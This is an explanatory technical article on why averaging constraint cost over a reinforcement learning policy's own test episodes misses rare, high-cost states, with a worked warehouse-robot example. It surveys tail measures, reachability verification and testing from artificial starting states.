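# Why testing a constrained policy on its own behaviour misses rare, costly states

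## Constraints, costs and the states a policy visits

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high numerical score. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the agent to keep some measure of harm below a limit. Developers usually check this by running the trained agent many times and averaging the harm over the runs. Because the average depends mostly on common situations, a situation that the agent rarely enters hardly changes it, even if the harm there is severe. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to test these agents, such as starting them in unusual situations or searching for conditions under which they fail.

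### The constrained Markov decision process

A *state* describes the agent's situation at one moment. For a warehouse robot, it might include the robot's position, speed and load, and the positions of shelves and people. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action (the Markov property). A *policy* is the rule, usually a trained neural network, that the agent uses to choose an action in each state. The *reward* is a number the agent receives at each step for progress on its task. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to the end of the task.

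A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, adds a *constraint cost*: a second number, recorded at each step, that measures harm and stays separate from the reward. Eitan Altman set out the theory in a 1999 book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as low delays and high throughput. In safety research the constraint usually takes this form:

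$$J_C(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

Here π is the policy, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, c is the constraint cost and T is the last step. E_π is the average over all episodes the policy could produce, weighted by probability. The *cost limit* d is the highest average constraint cost allowed per episode. The designer wants the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy the inequality.

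Ray, Achiam and Amodei use this form in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for Safety Gym, a collection of simulated tasks in which robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes while avoiding hazards. Each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, and a human designer picks d. The paper also explains that cost should be kept separate from reward because, if harm is instead a penalty within the reward, nobody can work out before training which penalty corresponds to a given safety requirement. A small penalty leaves the agent unsafe, and a severe one may stop it from learning anything.

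An early algorithm for such problems comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. In one of their tasks a simulated agent earns 10 for each apple it collects and incurs a cost of 1 for each bomb, over episodes of 15 steps. The cost limit is 0.1, or roughly one bomb in every ten episodes. (Achiam and colleagues discount later costs: they multiply the cost at step t by γ to the power t, with γ set to 0.995. In a 15-step episode this changes little, but a cost at step 500 counts for only about 8% of the same cost at the start. The formula above has no discount.)

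### How often the policy is in each state

The expected cost of an episode has a second form, and it matters more for testing. The average of a sum equals the sum of the averages, so one can work out the expected cost step by step. At step t the policy is in state s with some probability, and while there it incurs an average cost c̄(s) for that step. Adding up over the whole episode gives

$$v_\pi(s)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}P(s_t=s\mid\pi),\qquad J_C(\pi)=\sum_s v_\pi(s)\,\bar c_\pi(s)$$

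v(s) is the average number of steps per episode that the policy spends in state s. These numbers form the *visitation distribution* over states. Strictly, they should be divided by the episode length so that they sum to one, but the undivided counts are easier to use. The expected cost is the sum over all states of v(s) times the cost of s. *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Optimal Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2021) gives the same identity for fixed-length episodes, with visits counted separately for each step and action. Achiam and colleagues give the discounted version.

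The visitation distribution depends on the starting states, the policy and how the environment responds to the policy's actions. A change in any of these can change which states the policy visits, for example when a robot moves from the test hall to a customer's building.

The set of states a policy visits can also be very narrow. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to cross a small grid-shaped island without stepping into the water. Early penalties for falling in made one version of the agent so cautious that it moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until the episode timed out at 100 steps. It avoided the water but seldom reached the goal. Testing such a policy on its own episodes yields plenty of data about those squares and almost none about the shoreline.

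### Cost-to-go and the wet ramp

Visitation measures how often the policy is in a state. A separate quantity, the *cost-to-go*, measures what happens from that state onward:

$$V_C^\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=t}^{T} c(s_k,a_k)\;\middle|\;s_t=s\right]$$

The cost-to-go from state s is the constraint cost expected from s to the end of the episode if the policy continues from there. If episodes have a fixed length, the state includes the time remaining. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the cost-to-go like the usual value function, with cost in place of reward, then average it over the starting states to get the quantity that the cost limit applies to. So a CMDP directly limits only the average cost-to-go over starting states.

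For every other state, the limit d is indirect and can be extremely loose. The cost-to-go V(s) is conditional on reaching s, so it does not depend on the probability of getting there. If costs are never negative and the policy enters s in a fraction p of episodes, those episodes contribute at least pV(s) to the average cost. A policy that meets the limit must therefore have V(s) ≤ d/p. This allows a cost-to-go of up to twice the limit when p is one half, and up to 100,000 times the limit when p is one in 100,000.

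For example, a warehouse robot has a cost limit of 0.1 per episode. Routine minor contacts with shelves and pallets cost 0.05 per episode on average. In 1 in 100,000 episodes, the robot enters a wet ramp, where it has a 0.8 probability of incurring a cost of 50. Excluding minor contacts, its cost-to-go on the ramp is 0.8 × 50 = 40.

| Source of cost | Share of episodes | Average cost when it applies | Added to the average episode |
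|---|---|---|---|
| Routine minor contacts | all | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Wet ramp | 1 in 100,000 | 40 | 0.0004 |
| Total | | | 0.0504 |

The robot satisfies its constraint with almost half the allowance to spare, even though its expected cost-to-go on the ramp is 40, which is 400 times the limit. Counting by visitation again gives a contribution of 0.0004 to the average cost, from 0.000008 severe accidents per episode at 50 each. The cost-to-go on the ramp could rise to 5,000 before the average reached the limit of 0.1.

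Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, object to the expected-cost measure because it treats infrequent severe costs as equal to frequent mild ones. An accident costing 50 once in 125,000 episodes has the same weight in the average as a scratch costing 0.0004 in every episode. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the costs represent. Averaging may be reasonable if 50 is a repair bill, since the owner of a large fleet ends up paying the average, but few people would accept the exchange if 50 stood for an injured worker.

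### Three kinds of constraint

Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint. For the purpose of testing, it is enough to distinguish three.

The CMDP constraint above is **a limit on average cost**, by far the most common kind. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) adopts it as the default because it covers many practical cases and has well-developed theory. It somewhat restricts severe accidents. With a limit of 0.1 and no negative costs, at most 1 episode in 500 can have a cost of 50 or more, since a larger share would alone push the average over the limit. This is a weak assurance for a warehouse that runs thousands of episodes a day, because several such episodes could happen daily within the limit.

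To set **a limit on the probability of any violation**, the designer marks some states as unsafe and requires that the chance of entering any of them during an episode stay below a number δ. If the unsafe states are those in which the robot has a severe accident, its violation probability is 0.000008. It passes if δ is 0.0001 and fails if δ is 0.000001. The constraint treats all violations alike, however much harm they do.

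A **state-wise constraint** limits the cost of each step, whatever state the policy is in. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a robot arm, whose motors can be permanently damaged if they exceed their torque limit even once. Formally, the constraint must hold with probability 1 ("almost surely") at every step, so it covers every state that the policy has any chance of reaching. The robot violates such a constraint if the limit per step is below 50, even if it enters the ramp only once in a billion episodes. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, rank these constraints among the most common in real applications and among the hardest to satisfy. Wachi and colleagues note that a policy usually earns less reward under an almost-sure constraint.

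A limit on average cost can stand in for a limit on probability if the designer chooses the cost to suit. The probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps, so a limit on the expected number also limits the probability. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives each unsafe step in an episode of T+1 steps a cost of 1 − δ/(T+1), and each safe step a cost of −δ/(T+1). Without discounting, the total for an episode is the number of unsafe steps minus δ. If the expected total is at most zero, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, and so is the probability of a violation. The substitution is conservative, because an episode with ten unsafe steps counts ten times. The cost limit helps with the ramp only if the designer sets δ below eight in a million.

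Another option is to average over only the worst episodes. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, call a policy tail-safe if the mean cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the limit, and use this to identify policies that pass on the ordinary average but fail in the tail. The measure is sensitive to bad episodes that make up a few per cent of the total, but hardly sensitive to much rarer ones. Episodes with the ramp make up at most one in 10,000 of the robot's worst tenth, so the ramp adds no more than 0.004 to the tail average.

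### What on-policy evaluation computes

*On-policy evaluation* means judging a policy by test episodes that it produces itself from the usual starting states. A *test episode*, or rollout, is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task. The tester runs n of them, adds up the constraint cost C_i of each, and takes the mean:

$$\hat J_C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}C_i$$

On-policy evaluation estimates J_C, so it directly addresses the limit on average cost. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) averages over a finite number of episodes in its experiments, because computing the exact expected cost would require infinitely many. It states that the constraint does not guarantee that any single episode stays within the limit. The paper also proves that, with high probability over the learning process, every policy selected for use meets the limit on average. This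 guarantee does not extend to individual episodes either.

Benchmarks mostly score policies this way. Ray and colleagues report the average cost per episode and rank every agent that fails the constraint below every agent that satisfies it. They rearrange the obstacles at random before each episode, which gives a much wider range of starting states than a fixed layout, but rare arrangements still have little weight in the average. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) trains policies using information about which individual states are safe, but evaluates them with the standard protocol for comparison with earlier methods. A policy counts as safe if its average episode cost is within a limit of 5 or 10, depending on the task.

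The same episodes can be used to test the other kinds of constraint, but less reliably. The share of episodes that contain a violation gives only a crude estimate of the violation probability when violations are rare. Tail averages also need many episodes. *BCPPO* (2026), which adds occasional cost spikes to standard tasks to study the tail, uses 20 test episodes per trained policy, so the "worst 5%" is the single worst episode. If a rule must hold in every state, one bad step is enough to refute it, but clean episodes cannot confirm it for states that the policy did not enter, however many are run.

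The estimated cost per episode equals a sum over states of the observed number of visits per episode times the average cost observed there. A state with no visits contributes zero, whatever the policy would have done in it. Suppose that the warehouse robot completes 1,000 test episodes and none of them includes the ramp. The tester will find an average cost of about 0.05 per episode and conclude that the robot meets its limit of 0.1. That conclusion is correct, and leaving out the ramp has shifted the estimate by only 0.0004. But the test records contain no step on the ramp, so the tester cannot learn from them that the cost-to-go there is 40.

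## Why test episodes seldom reach the costly states

After 1,000 test episodes without an accident, the tester of the warehouse robot has a good estimate of its average cost. To conclude that the robot is safe to deploy, the tester needs three further premises:

- The test had enough episodes for a serious failure to show up, if the policy is prone to one.
- Average cost captures the harm that matters.
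- Deployment resembles the test, so the robot will visit the same states about as often.

Even if deployment matches the test exactly, the number of episodes may be too small and the average may be the wrong measure.

### How many clean episodes are enough

Suppose that a failure happens in a fraction p of episodes and that the episodes are independent of each other. A single episode misses the failure with probability 1 − p, so N episodes all miss it with probability

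$$P(\text{no failure in }N\text{ episodes})=(1-p)^N\approx e^{-pN}$$

The approximation holds when p is small. The robot has a severe accident in 8 out of a million episodes, so for 10,000 test episodes pN is 0.08, and the chance of seeing at least one accident is about 8%. With 1,000 episodes it is 0.8%.

The same formula shows what a clean result says about p. The tester looks for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

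$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

A clean result would have been even less likely at any higher rate. Statisticians call this value a 95% upper confidence bound, and they call the shortcut 3/N the rule of three. For 10,000 clean episodes the bound is 3 in 10,000, almost 40 times the robot's real accident rate. The tester cannot distinguish this robot from one that never has accidents, or from one that has an accident every 4,000 episodes on average.

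| Failure rate per episode | Chance of seeing a failure in 1,000 episodes | Chance in 10,000 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | about 30,000 |
| 8 in 1,000,000 (the robot) | 0.8% | 8% | about 374,000 |

*ProbTest* (2025) presents a tool for testing programs whose behaviour is partly random, and uses this arithmetic to decide how often to repeat a test. On trained reinforcement learning agents, the tool ran one check 299 times and the others 2,995 times, the numbers in the table for failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. The paper also estimates each agent's violation rate from 100,000 runs. When that rate was above the target, the tool found a violation at least 99% of the time. In one task, crossing a frozen lake, violations became rarer with more training.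 A fixed number of test runs is therefore less likely to expose failures in a well-trained agent than in a poorly trained one.

GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) also use the exact form of the bound in *CORE-RL*, for policies that a buyer can run but not inspect. They test each policy in 10,000 episodes per setting. One policy, for a simulated four-legged robot, never had an episode with a cost above 100 in the standard setting, but the upper bound on the rate of such episodes is still about 4 in 10,000. This is a little more than 3/N because they want 90% confidence in nine noise settings at once, which requires about 99% in each. The usual margin of error, based on the normal distribution, would be useless here because it is zero when no failures are observed.

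A bound of this size can be enough to show that the robot meets its limit on average cost. If the tester knows that no accident costs more than 50, a rate of at most 3 in 10,000 adds at most 0.015 to the average, and the robot still meets its limit of 0.1. But this depends on knowing the maximum. An accident that costs 1,000 and happens on average once in 5,000 episodes would add 0.2 and break the limit, and a test of 10,000 episodes would still have about a 14% chance of missing it. Allowing for unseen high-cost episodes makes the bound on the average much looser. For one simulated car, GS and colleagues measured an average cost of 28.88 over 10,000 episodes, and their upper bound on the true average is 43.88.

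Whether it is realistic to run 374,000 episodes depends on the test setup. A fast simulator may run them in an afternoon, but it will include a wet ramp only if someone has added one. A physical robot that takes ten minutes per episode would need about seven years. Learned failure predictors can reduce the number of episodes needed by selecting risky conditions to test, but the tester then has to correct for that selection.

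### Rare states get little training as well

The test may never have checked whether the robot can handle the ramp, and training may not have taught it to. Standard training algorithms also learn from the policy's own episodes, so they have the same shortage of data.

These algorithms mostly rely on the *policy gradient*. They work out how the expected cost would change if each parameter of the network changed slightly, then adjust the parameters accordingly. Write θ for the parameters and Q(s,a) for the cost-to-go after taking action a in state s. The gradient of the expected cost is then

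$$\nabla_\theta J_C(\pi_\theta)=\sum_s v_\pi(s)\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q_C^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The inner sum measures how much the cost from state s onward would change if the policy chose slightly differently there. The outer sum weights this by v(s), the average number of visits to s per episode. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discounted version of the visitation distribution for both the reward and cost gradients.

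The formula does account for severity. A state visited a thousandth as often as another has the same influence if the choice of action there changes the cost a thousand times as much. On the ramp, the best action could reduce the cost by 40. If the robot makes one decision there per visit, the ramp's weighted stake is 40 divided by 100,000, or 0.0004, compared with 0.05 for routine contacts. So even an algorithm that computed the gradient exactly would work almost entirely on reducing scratches.

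In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from a batch of recent episodes, and a state that does not occur in the batch contributes nothing to the estimate. GS and colleagues trained their policies for 10 million steps, in rounds of 20,000. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained for the same total on similar tasks, with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. At that length, 10 million steps make 10,000 episodes, with 20 in each round. If the warehouse robot trained for 10,000 episodes, with the same small chance of entering the ramp in each as it has now, there is a 90% chance that it never entered the ramp during training. A clumsier policy early in training may have gone there more often, but later updates could have erased what it learned.

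*CSPO* (2026) sets out an identity, the *performance difference lemma*, that helps to explain why it may not survive. For an old policy π and a new policy π′ with discounted costs,

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\left[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\right]$$

Here d is the discounted visitation distribution, scaled to sum to one, and A(s,a) is the extra cost-to-go from taking action a in state s instead of following the old policy. A change in behaviour in one state therefore affects the expected cost only in proportion to how often the new policy visits that state. The policy uses the same network parameters in every state, so an update that makes the robot faster in dry aisles can also make it faster on the wet ramp. If it does, the average cost rises too little for anyone to notice, and training does not reverse the change.

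The algorithm also has no episodes from the new policy when it computes the update, so it uses the states that the old policy visited. It keeps each update small so that the two policies' state distributions stay close. But a state that the new policy would enter more often is still weighted by how often the old policy entered it.

The cost limit can also reduce the pressure to lower cost further. Lagrangian methods, a common family of constrained algorithms, add a weighted cost penalty to the objective. They raise the weight while the measured cost is above the limit and lower it while the cost is below. The warehouse robot's average cost is about half its limit, so the weight falls towards zero and the algorithm mostly optimises for reward.

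Constrained training also steers the policy away from places where it has incurred costs before. The designer intends this, but as a result the policy gets little training in getting out of them. In the island task of Mani and colleagues, stepping into the water ends the episode, so the agent never learns what to do afterwards. The cautious agent that stayed near the start also failed to learn which squares were dangerous. Its value estimates were low everywhere and differed little between squares at the water's edge and those further inland. When the researchers added the distance to the nearest water to the agent's input, it explored more of the island and learned to reach the goal.

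Gao and colleagues report that episodes with extreme costs are scarce at the start of training and become rarer as it continues. Their algorithm therefore keeps episodes from earlier policies, replays the extreme ones more often and fits a statistical curve to the upper tail of the cost distribution. It then requires a point in that tail, instead of the average, to stay within the limit. With this method, average cost stayed within a limit of 25 in their navigation tasks, while Constrained Policy Optimization exceeded it in one of them. But the method needs some costly episodes. If no training episode has reached the ramp, there is nothing to replay, and a curve fitted to minor contacts is unlikely to predict an accident that costs 50.

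### Can a policy learn safety from few violations?

One experiment suggests that a policy can stay within its limit after training on relatively few violations. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* introduces FOCAL, a method that learns only from a fixed set of recorded episodes. FOCAL trains a *hazard critic*, a network that predicts whether an action in a given state will lead to a violation, and uses it to guide the policy.

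The experiment used three tasks in which a simulated robot earns reward for running and incurs a cost when it exceeds a speed threshold. For each task, FOCAL's developers kept only the 20% of recorded episodes with the lowest total cost and trained new policies on them. In testing, the average cost rounded to zero on all three tasks, against a limit of 10. Two of the robots earned much less reward than when trained on the full data. Their scores, where 1 is the best episode in the dataset, fell from 0.81 to 0.46 for the four-legged Ant and from 0.83 to 0.27 for the one-legged Hopper. The score barely changed for the third robot, HalfCheetah.

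This is evidence against a simple version of the argument above, in which a policy with little experience of violations goes on to commit many. It is much weaker evidence about rare states. The reduced datasets still contained many violations, with average episode costs of 10.46, 18.87 and 10.79, all above the limit. Episodes with no cost made up less than 3% of the original data, too few to train on. A speed threshold is also relatively easy to avoid crossing, because a robot approaches it gradually during ordinary running and can slow down. Slowing down may be why two of the robots lost so much reward. A policy gets no such gradual warning of a wet ramp that appears in none of the recorded episodes.

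The test was small, with 20 episodes for each of three trained policies per task. If a policy completes 20 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is 14%. The policies evidently do not break the speed limit routinely, but a policy that broke it in 10% of episodes would still have a 12% chance of completing the test without a violation.

FOCAL also reports how often the hazard critic was wrong. On three other tasks where violations occurred, the critic had classified the chosen action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation. On the Ant running task, there were no violations in 20,000 steps, so this error rate could not be calculated. Those episodes therefore do not show whether the critic would recognise a dangerous state if the robot entered one. The paper acknowledges that the critic's accuracy depends on how well the data cover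 the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and that the method gives no guarantee for individual states at deployment.

### Following sets of states instead of samples

The number of test episodes needed to find a failure grows in proportion to 1/p, so for very rare failures sampling becomes impractical. *Set-based reachability analysis* avoids sampling altogether. It starts from the set of all possible starting states, S₀, and computes the set of states that the policy could be in after each step:

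$$S_{i+1}=\{f(s,\pi(s)) : s\in S_i\}$$

The function f gives the next state for each state and action. If none of the sets of reachable states up to step n overlaps the unsafe region, no episode can violate the constraint within n steps. This holds regardless of probability, because the set of starting states includes even those that would come up once in a billion episodes.

König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, apply the method to CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole. The state consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An episode fails if the pole tilts by more than about 12 degrees or the cart moves too far from the centre. Their policies are decision trees, which choose an action by comparing one of the four numbers with a threshold, then another, until they reach an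 answer. This makes the analysis easier, because each answer applies to a box-shaped region of states. The procedure is as follows:

1. Enclose all starting states in one box.
2. Cut the box along the thresholds of the tree, so that the policy takes the same action everywhere in each piece.
3. Compute where each piece could go in one step, and draw a new box around the result.
4. Discard any box that lies inside another with the same action.
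5. Check whether any box extends into the unsafe region. If none does, repeat from step 2 until the chosen number of steps.

The new box in step 3 is usually slightly larger than the set of states the policy can reach. A "safe" verdict is therefore a proof, but an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm caused by the extra space in the boxes.

König and colleagues trained 53 tree policies by two methods and picked three from each, all of which averaged at least 490 points over 30 episodes of CartPole. CartPole gives one point for every step until the episode fails, up to 500, so the score measures only how long a policy stays safe. Yet VESPA could not prove any of the six safe for even 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped at step 27.

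Since an unsafe verdict can be wrong, the researchers also searched for actual failures and found them in two of the six policies. One of these policies failed before step 200 from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 episodes has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of showing a failure, and reaching a 95% chance would take about 25 million episodes. It is unknown whether the other four policies ever fail within 200 steps. All six passed a check of the first 10 steps, which is as far as earlier work on tree policies for CartPole had gone.

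König and colleagues then used the verifier's results for training. From each box that reached the unsafe region, they traced the recorded actions back to where the trouble began, which was 10 steps earlier in CartPole. Half of the new training episodes started in these earlier regions and half from the usual starting states. After each round, they verified the policy again and rejected it if it had become worse. A comparison group went through the same procedure, but all its training episodes started from the usual states.

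In CartPole, the average number of steps proved safe rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, versus 85.2 in the comparison group. Two rounds with the traced-back regions achieved about as much as ten without them. But the policies' average score fell from 496 to 423, possibly because the new training episodes ended at step 200 while the score counts 500 steps. The verifier proved no policy safe for all 200 steps, since it ran out of memory first in 40 of the 48 runs.

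Results were better on the second task, MountainCar, in which a car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to climb out. Here "safe" means that the car reaches the top within 200 steps from every possible starting position, so the property concerns completing the task more than avoiding harm. None of the original policies was safe in this sense. After at most five rounds, 53 of the 60 runs with traced-back starts ended with a proof of safety, against 46 of 60 comparison runs. Each run was paired with a comparison run that used the same original policy and random seed. Both succeeded in 42 pairs, only the run with traced-back starts in 11, and only the comparison run in 4. The advantage is fairly small, and some of it could be luck.

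False alarms seem to matter more in CartPole than in MountainCar. Of the MountainCar starting regions that the verifier could not prove safe, 98.6% contained a real failing episode. In CartPole, the researchers split the part of the starting box that led to the first violation into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, all the smaller boxes stayed safe past the step where the first analysis reported a violation. The numbers of safe steps for CartPole are therefore probably too low.

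The method also needs an exact model of the environment, and the effort grows with the number of variables in the state and the size of the policy. CartPole has only four variables and already exhausts the memory. For the warehouse robot, someone would have to write equations for tyres on wet concrete and for people walking between the shelves, and any proof would hold only as far as those equations were right. Reachability analysis therefore cannot yet replace testing for most real robots. Still, the CartPole result shows that a policy with a near-perfect score can have failures that no ordinary test would find.

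### Do states this rare matter?

Even with enough episodes, a tester who looks only at the average cost can miss the costly ones. GS and colleagues trained several policies with a limit of 25 on the average cost, then counted the test episodes that cost more than 100. These made up 2% to 4% of episodes in the navigation tasks, where a simulated car or a simple point-shaped robot has to reach goals. One of the point robots still passed their reliability test, because they allowed a failure rate of 5%.

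A tester with a few hundred episodes can easily find episodes as common as these by looking at the whole distribution instead of the mean. The ramp is a harder case, but one can object that such rare states hardly matter. Routine contacts add 125 times as much to the average cost as the ramp does, so a designer who wants to reduce total harm should work on them first. No machine is free of risk, and a cost limit sets how much is acceptable. Removing the last rare failures can also make a policy worse at its task, as the lower CartPole scores suggest.

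Much of this is true when the cost figures are accurate and there are few runs. A CartPole policy that drops its pole once in eight million episodes is good enough for almost any purpose. A single warehouse robot that completes 20 episodes a day would have a severe accident about once every 17 years.

Suppose a company's fleet of robots completes 10,000 episodes a day. It will have a severe accident about every 12 days, or 29 a year. A test of 10,000 episodes, which has an 8% chance of showing one, equals a single day of the fleet's work. Accidents contribute the same amount to the average for the fleet as for the single robot, but the fleet's owner can be practically certain of having accidents that the test probably did not reveal.

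The other reply concerns severity. *SB-TRPO* (2025) notes that most research on safe reinforcement learning permits a positive amount of cost, such as 25 per episode. It argues that no amount of catastrophic failure is acceptable in truly safety-critical uses, so it sets the cost limit to zero. Since costs are never negative, a policy can meet this limit only if it never enters an unsafe state. A zero limit gives the algorithm a clearer target, but it does not make testing easier. After 10,000 clean episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 3 in 10,000, whatever limit the designer chose.

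Averages are a problem even when the limit is above zero. The ramp's contribution is small only because someone chose a cost of 50 for the accident. If the accident injures a person and the designer sets its cost at 50,000, the ramp adds 0.4 to the average and the robot exceeds its limit four times over, although its behaviour and its clean test results are the same. In benchmarks such as Safety Gym, where every unsafe step costs 1, a light touch and a serious collision can receive the same cost. To dismiss a rare state because it adds little to the average, one needs to know roughly how often the policy enters it and how bad the result is, and clean test episodes give only an upper bound on the frequency.

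## Starting the policy in states it would not have reached

An ordinary test of the warehouse robot would need about ten million episodes to produce 100 visits to the wet ramp. A tester with a simulator can instead start the robot on the ramp, let the policy continue from there, and find in 100 short episodes that the robot usually has an accident. But it may be unfair to blame a policy for failing in a state it would hardly ever have entered, and the tester cannot tell from the result how much harm to expect in deployment.

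### Which failures count against the policy

Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sort states by how an agent could get to them from the usual start:

- **On-policy** states are those that the policy enters with a probability above some small threshold α.
- **Off-policy** states are reachable, because some other policy would enter them with a probability above α, but this policy does not.
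- **Unreachable** states are those that no policy enters with a probability above α. The rules of the environment must still apply in them, so a screen of random pixels does not count as a state of a video game.

Whether the wet ramp is on-policy or off-policy depends on the threshold α. The robot enters it in 1 of 100,000 episodes, so the ramp is on-policy if α is one in a million and off-policy if α is one in a thousand. A tester who can run only a few thousand episodes might as well treat it as off-policy. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) drops the threshold and calls a state reachable if any sequence of actions could lead there with non-zero probability. Its example of an unreachable state is a maze with a different background colour, since the agent's actions cannot change the colour.

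Any of these groups can include states in which harm is already certain. Tappler, Cano and colleagues (2022), in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call a state *bad* if every policy that starts there ends in an unsafe state with probability 1. *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability*, a method from control theory, computes the same kind of set, which *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes as the states from which a robot will fail despite its best efforts. If the warehouse robot is one metre from a rack and needs three metres to stop, it will hit the rack whatever it does. Its mistake was driving so fast towards the rack.

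One can therefore measure how much of the cost in a state is the policy's own doing:

$$\text{avoidable cost}(s)=V_C^\pi(s)-\min_{\pi'}V_C^{\pi'}(s)$$

The first term is the policy's cost-to-go from s, and the second is the lowest cost-to-go any policy could achieve from s. The avoidable cost is close to 40 on the wet ramp, because a robot that drove slowly would get down safely. It is zero one metre from the rack, where the cost-to-go may be 50 but no policy could lower it.

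*Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) makes the same distinction using sets of states. A policy's *feasible region* contains the states from which it never breaks the constraint, and the optimal feasible region contains those from which at least one policy never breaks it. Testers choosing artificial starts should look for states inside the optimal region but outside the policy's own. To find them, testers have to run the policy from candidate states, because, as *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) explains, a state can satisfy every constraint now and still lead this policy to a violation later.

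| Kind of state | Example for the warehouse robot | Does a failure count against the policy? |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | A dry aisle | Yes, and ordinary tests will probably find it |
| Off-policy but reachable | The wet ramp | Yes, in proportion to how often the robot might end up there |
| Unreachable in the test building | A corridor with glass doors | Only if the robot may work in a building that has one |
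| Harm already certain | Full speed, one metre from a rack | Not in this state, but perhaps in the seconds before it |

*SafeAdapt* (2026) defines a policy as safe only if it picks a safe action in every state where some action is unsafe, however rarely it reaches that state.

### Ways of making starting states

The simplest way is to **add noise to the usual starting state**. Many benchmarks already do this, but with very little noise. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) makes larger changes to LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm handles household objects. It varies seven factors, including the arm's initial position, which throws off the planned path and the final placement. In *RoboSeed* (2026), a model that completed 96.75% of the standard LIBERO tasks completed only 60.77% when the arm's initial position was changed, but about 94% when the lighting or background was changed. The categories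 are not equally difficult, so this comparison does not prove that starting positions are the main weakness. However, *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports a similar result for another model, which lost 36.5 percentage points from changed starts, more than from any other factor. These figures measure task success, so the failures can include harmless ones, such as an arm missing a cup and stopping.

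A second method is to **take a few random actions**. Witty and colleagues let the policy play for a while, made it take 10 or 20 random actions, and then gave control back. This needs no human players or second agent, and it reaches only states that the environment's rules can produce. However, a few random steps seldom lead far from the usual path. Twenty random movements would be unlikely to take the warehouse robot from its loading bay to a ramp at the other end of the building. Random actions can also end the episode before the policy gets control back.

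To start further from the states a policy reaches by itself, testers can **take states from people or other agents**. Witty and colleagues had four people play 30 games each and started the agent from points along the longer games. They also started it partway through games played by agents with different networks or training. *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an earlier version of the same agent as the source. In a simulated building, the pretrained policy ran 100 times to find which rooms it could reach. The fine-tuned policy then started from 10 random positions in each of those rooms, including any it no longer entered by itself. This is useful because fine-tuning often narrows the set of states a policy visits.

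The last method is to **start near a known safety boundary**. Tappler and colleagues did this for agents playing the video game Super Mario Bros. They first ran a search program that tried actions until it completed the level. Whenever Mario died, the program went back and tried something else. A *boundary state* is a point on the successful route where a wrong move had led into a dead end. Harm is not yet certain there, but one action can make it certain.

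Each test replayed the search program's actions up to a boundary state, then gave the agent control for 40 steps, and was repeated 10 times. The tests excluded dead ends, because an agent with no way out cannot show whether it has learned to avoid danger. Every starting state had at least one known solution, since the search program had finished the level from there.

An agent that could only run or jump to the right died in about 10% of these tests, and one with the largest set of moves died in about 38%. Both had trained for 80,000 episodes. Boundary states early in the level, where the agents had practised most, caused the fewest deaths, which fits the argument about visitation. Starting a few steps before or after each boundary state exposed further failures, including at points where the agent had passed the original test. The search took minutes on a laptop, compared with days of training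 on a cluster. But it needs an environment that the tester can reset and replay thousands of times, and a task that a simple search can solve.

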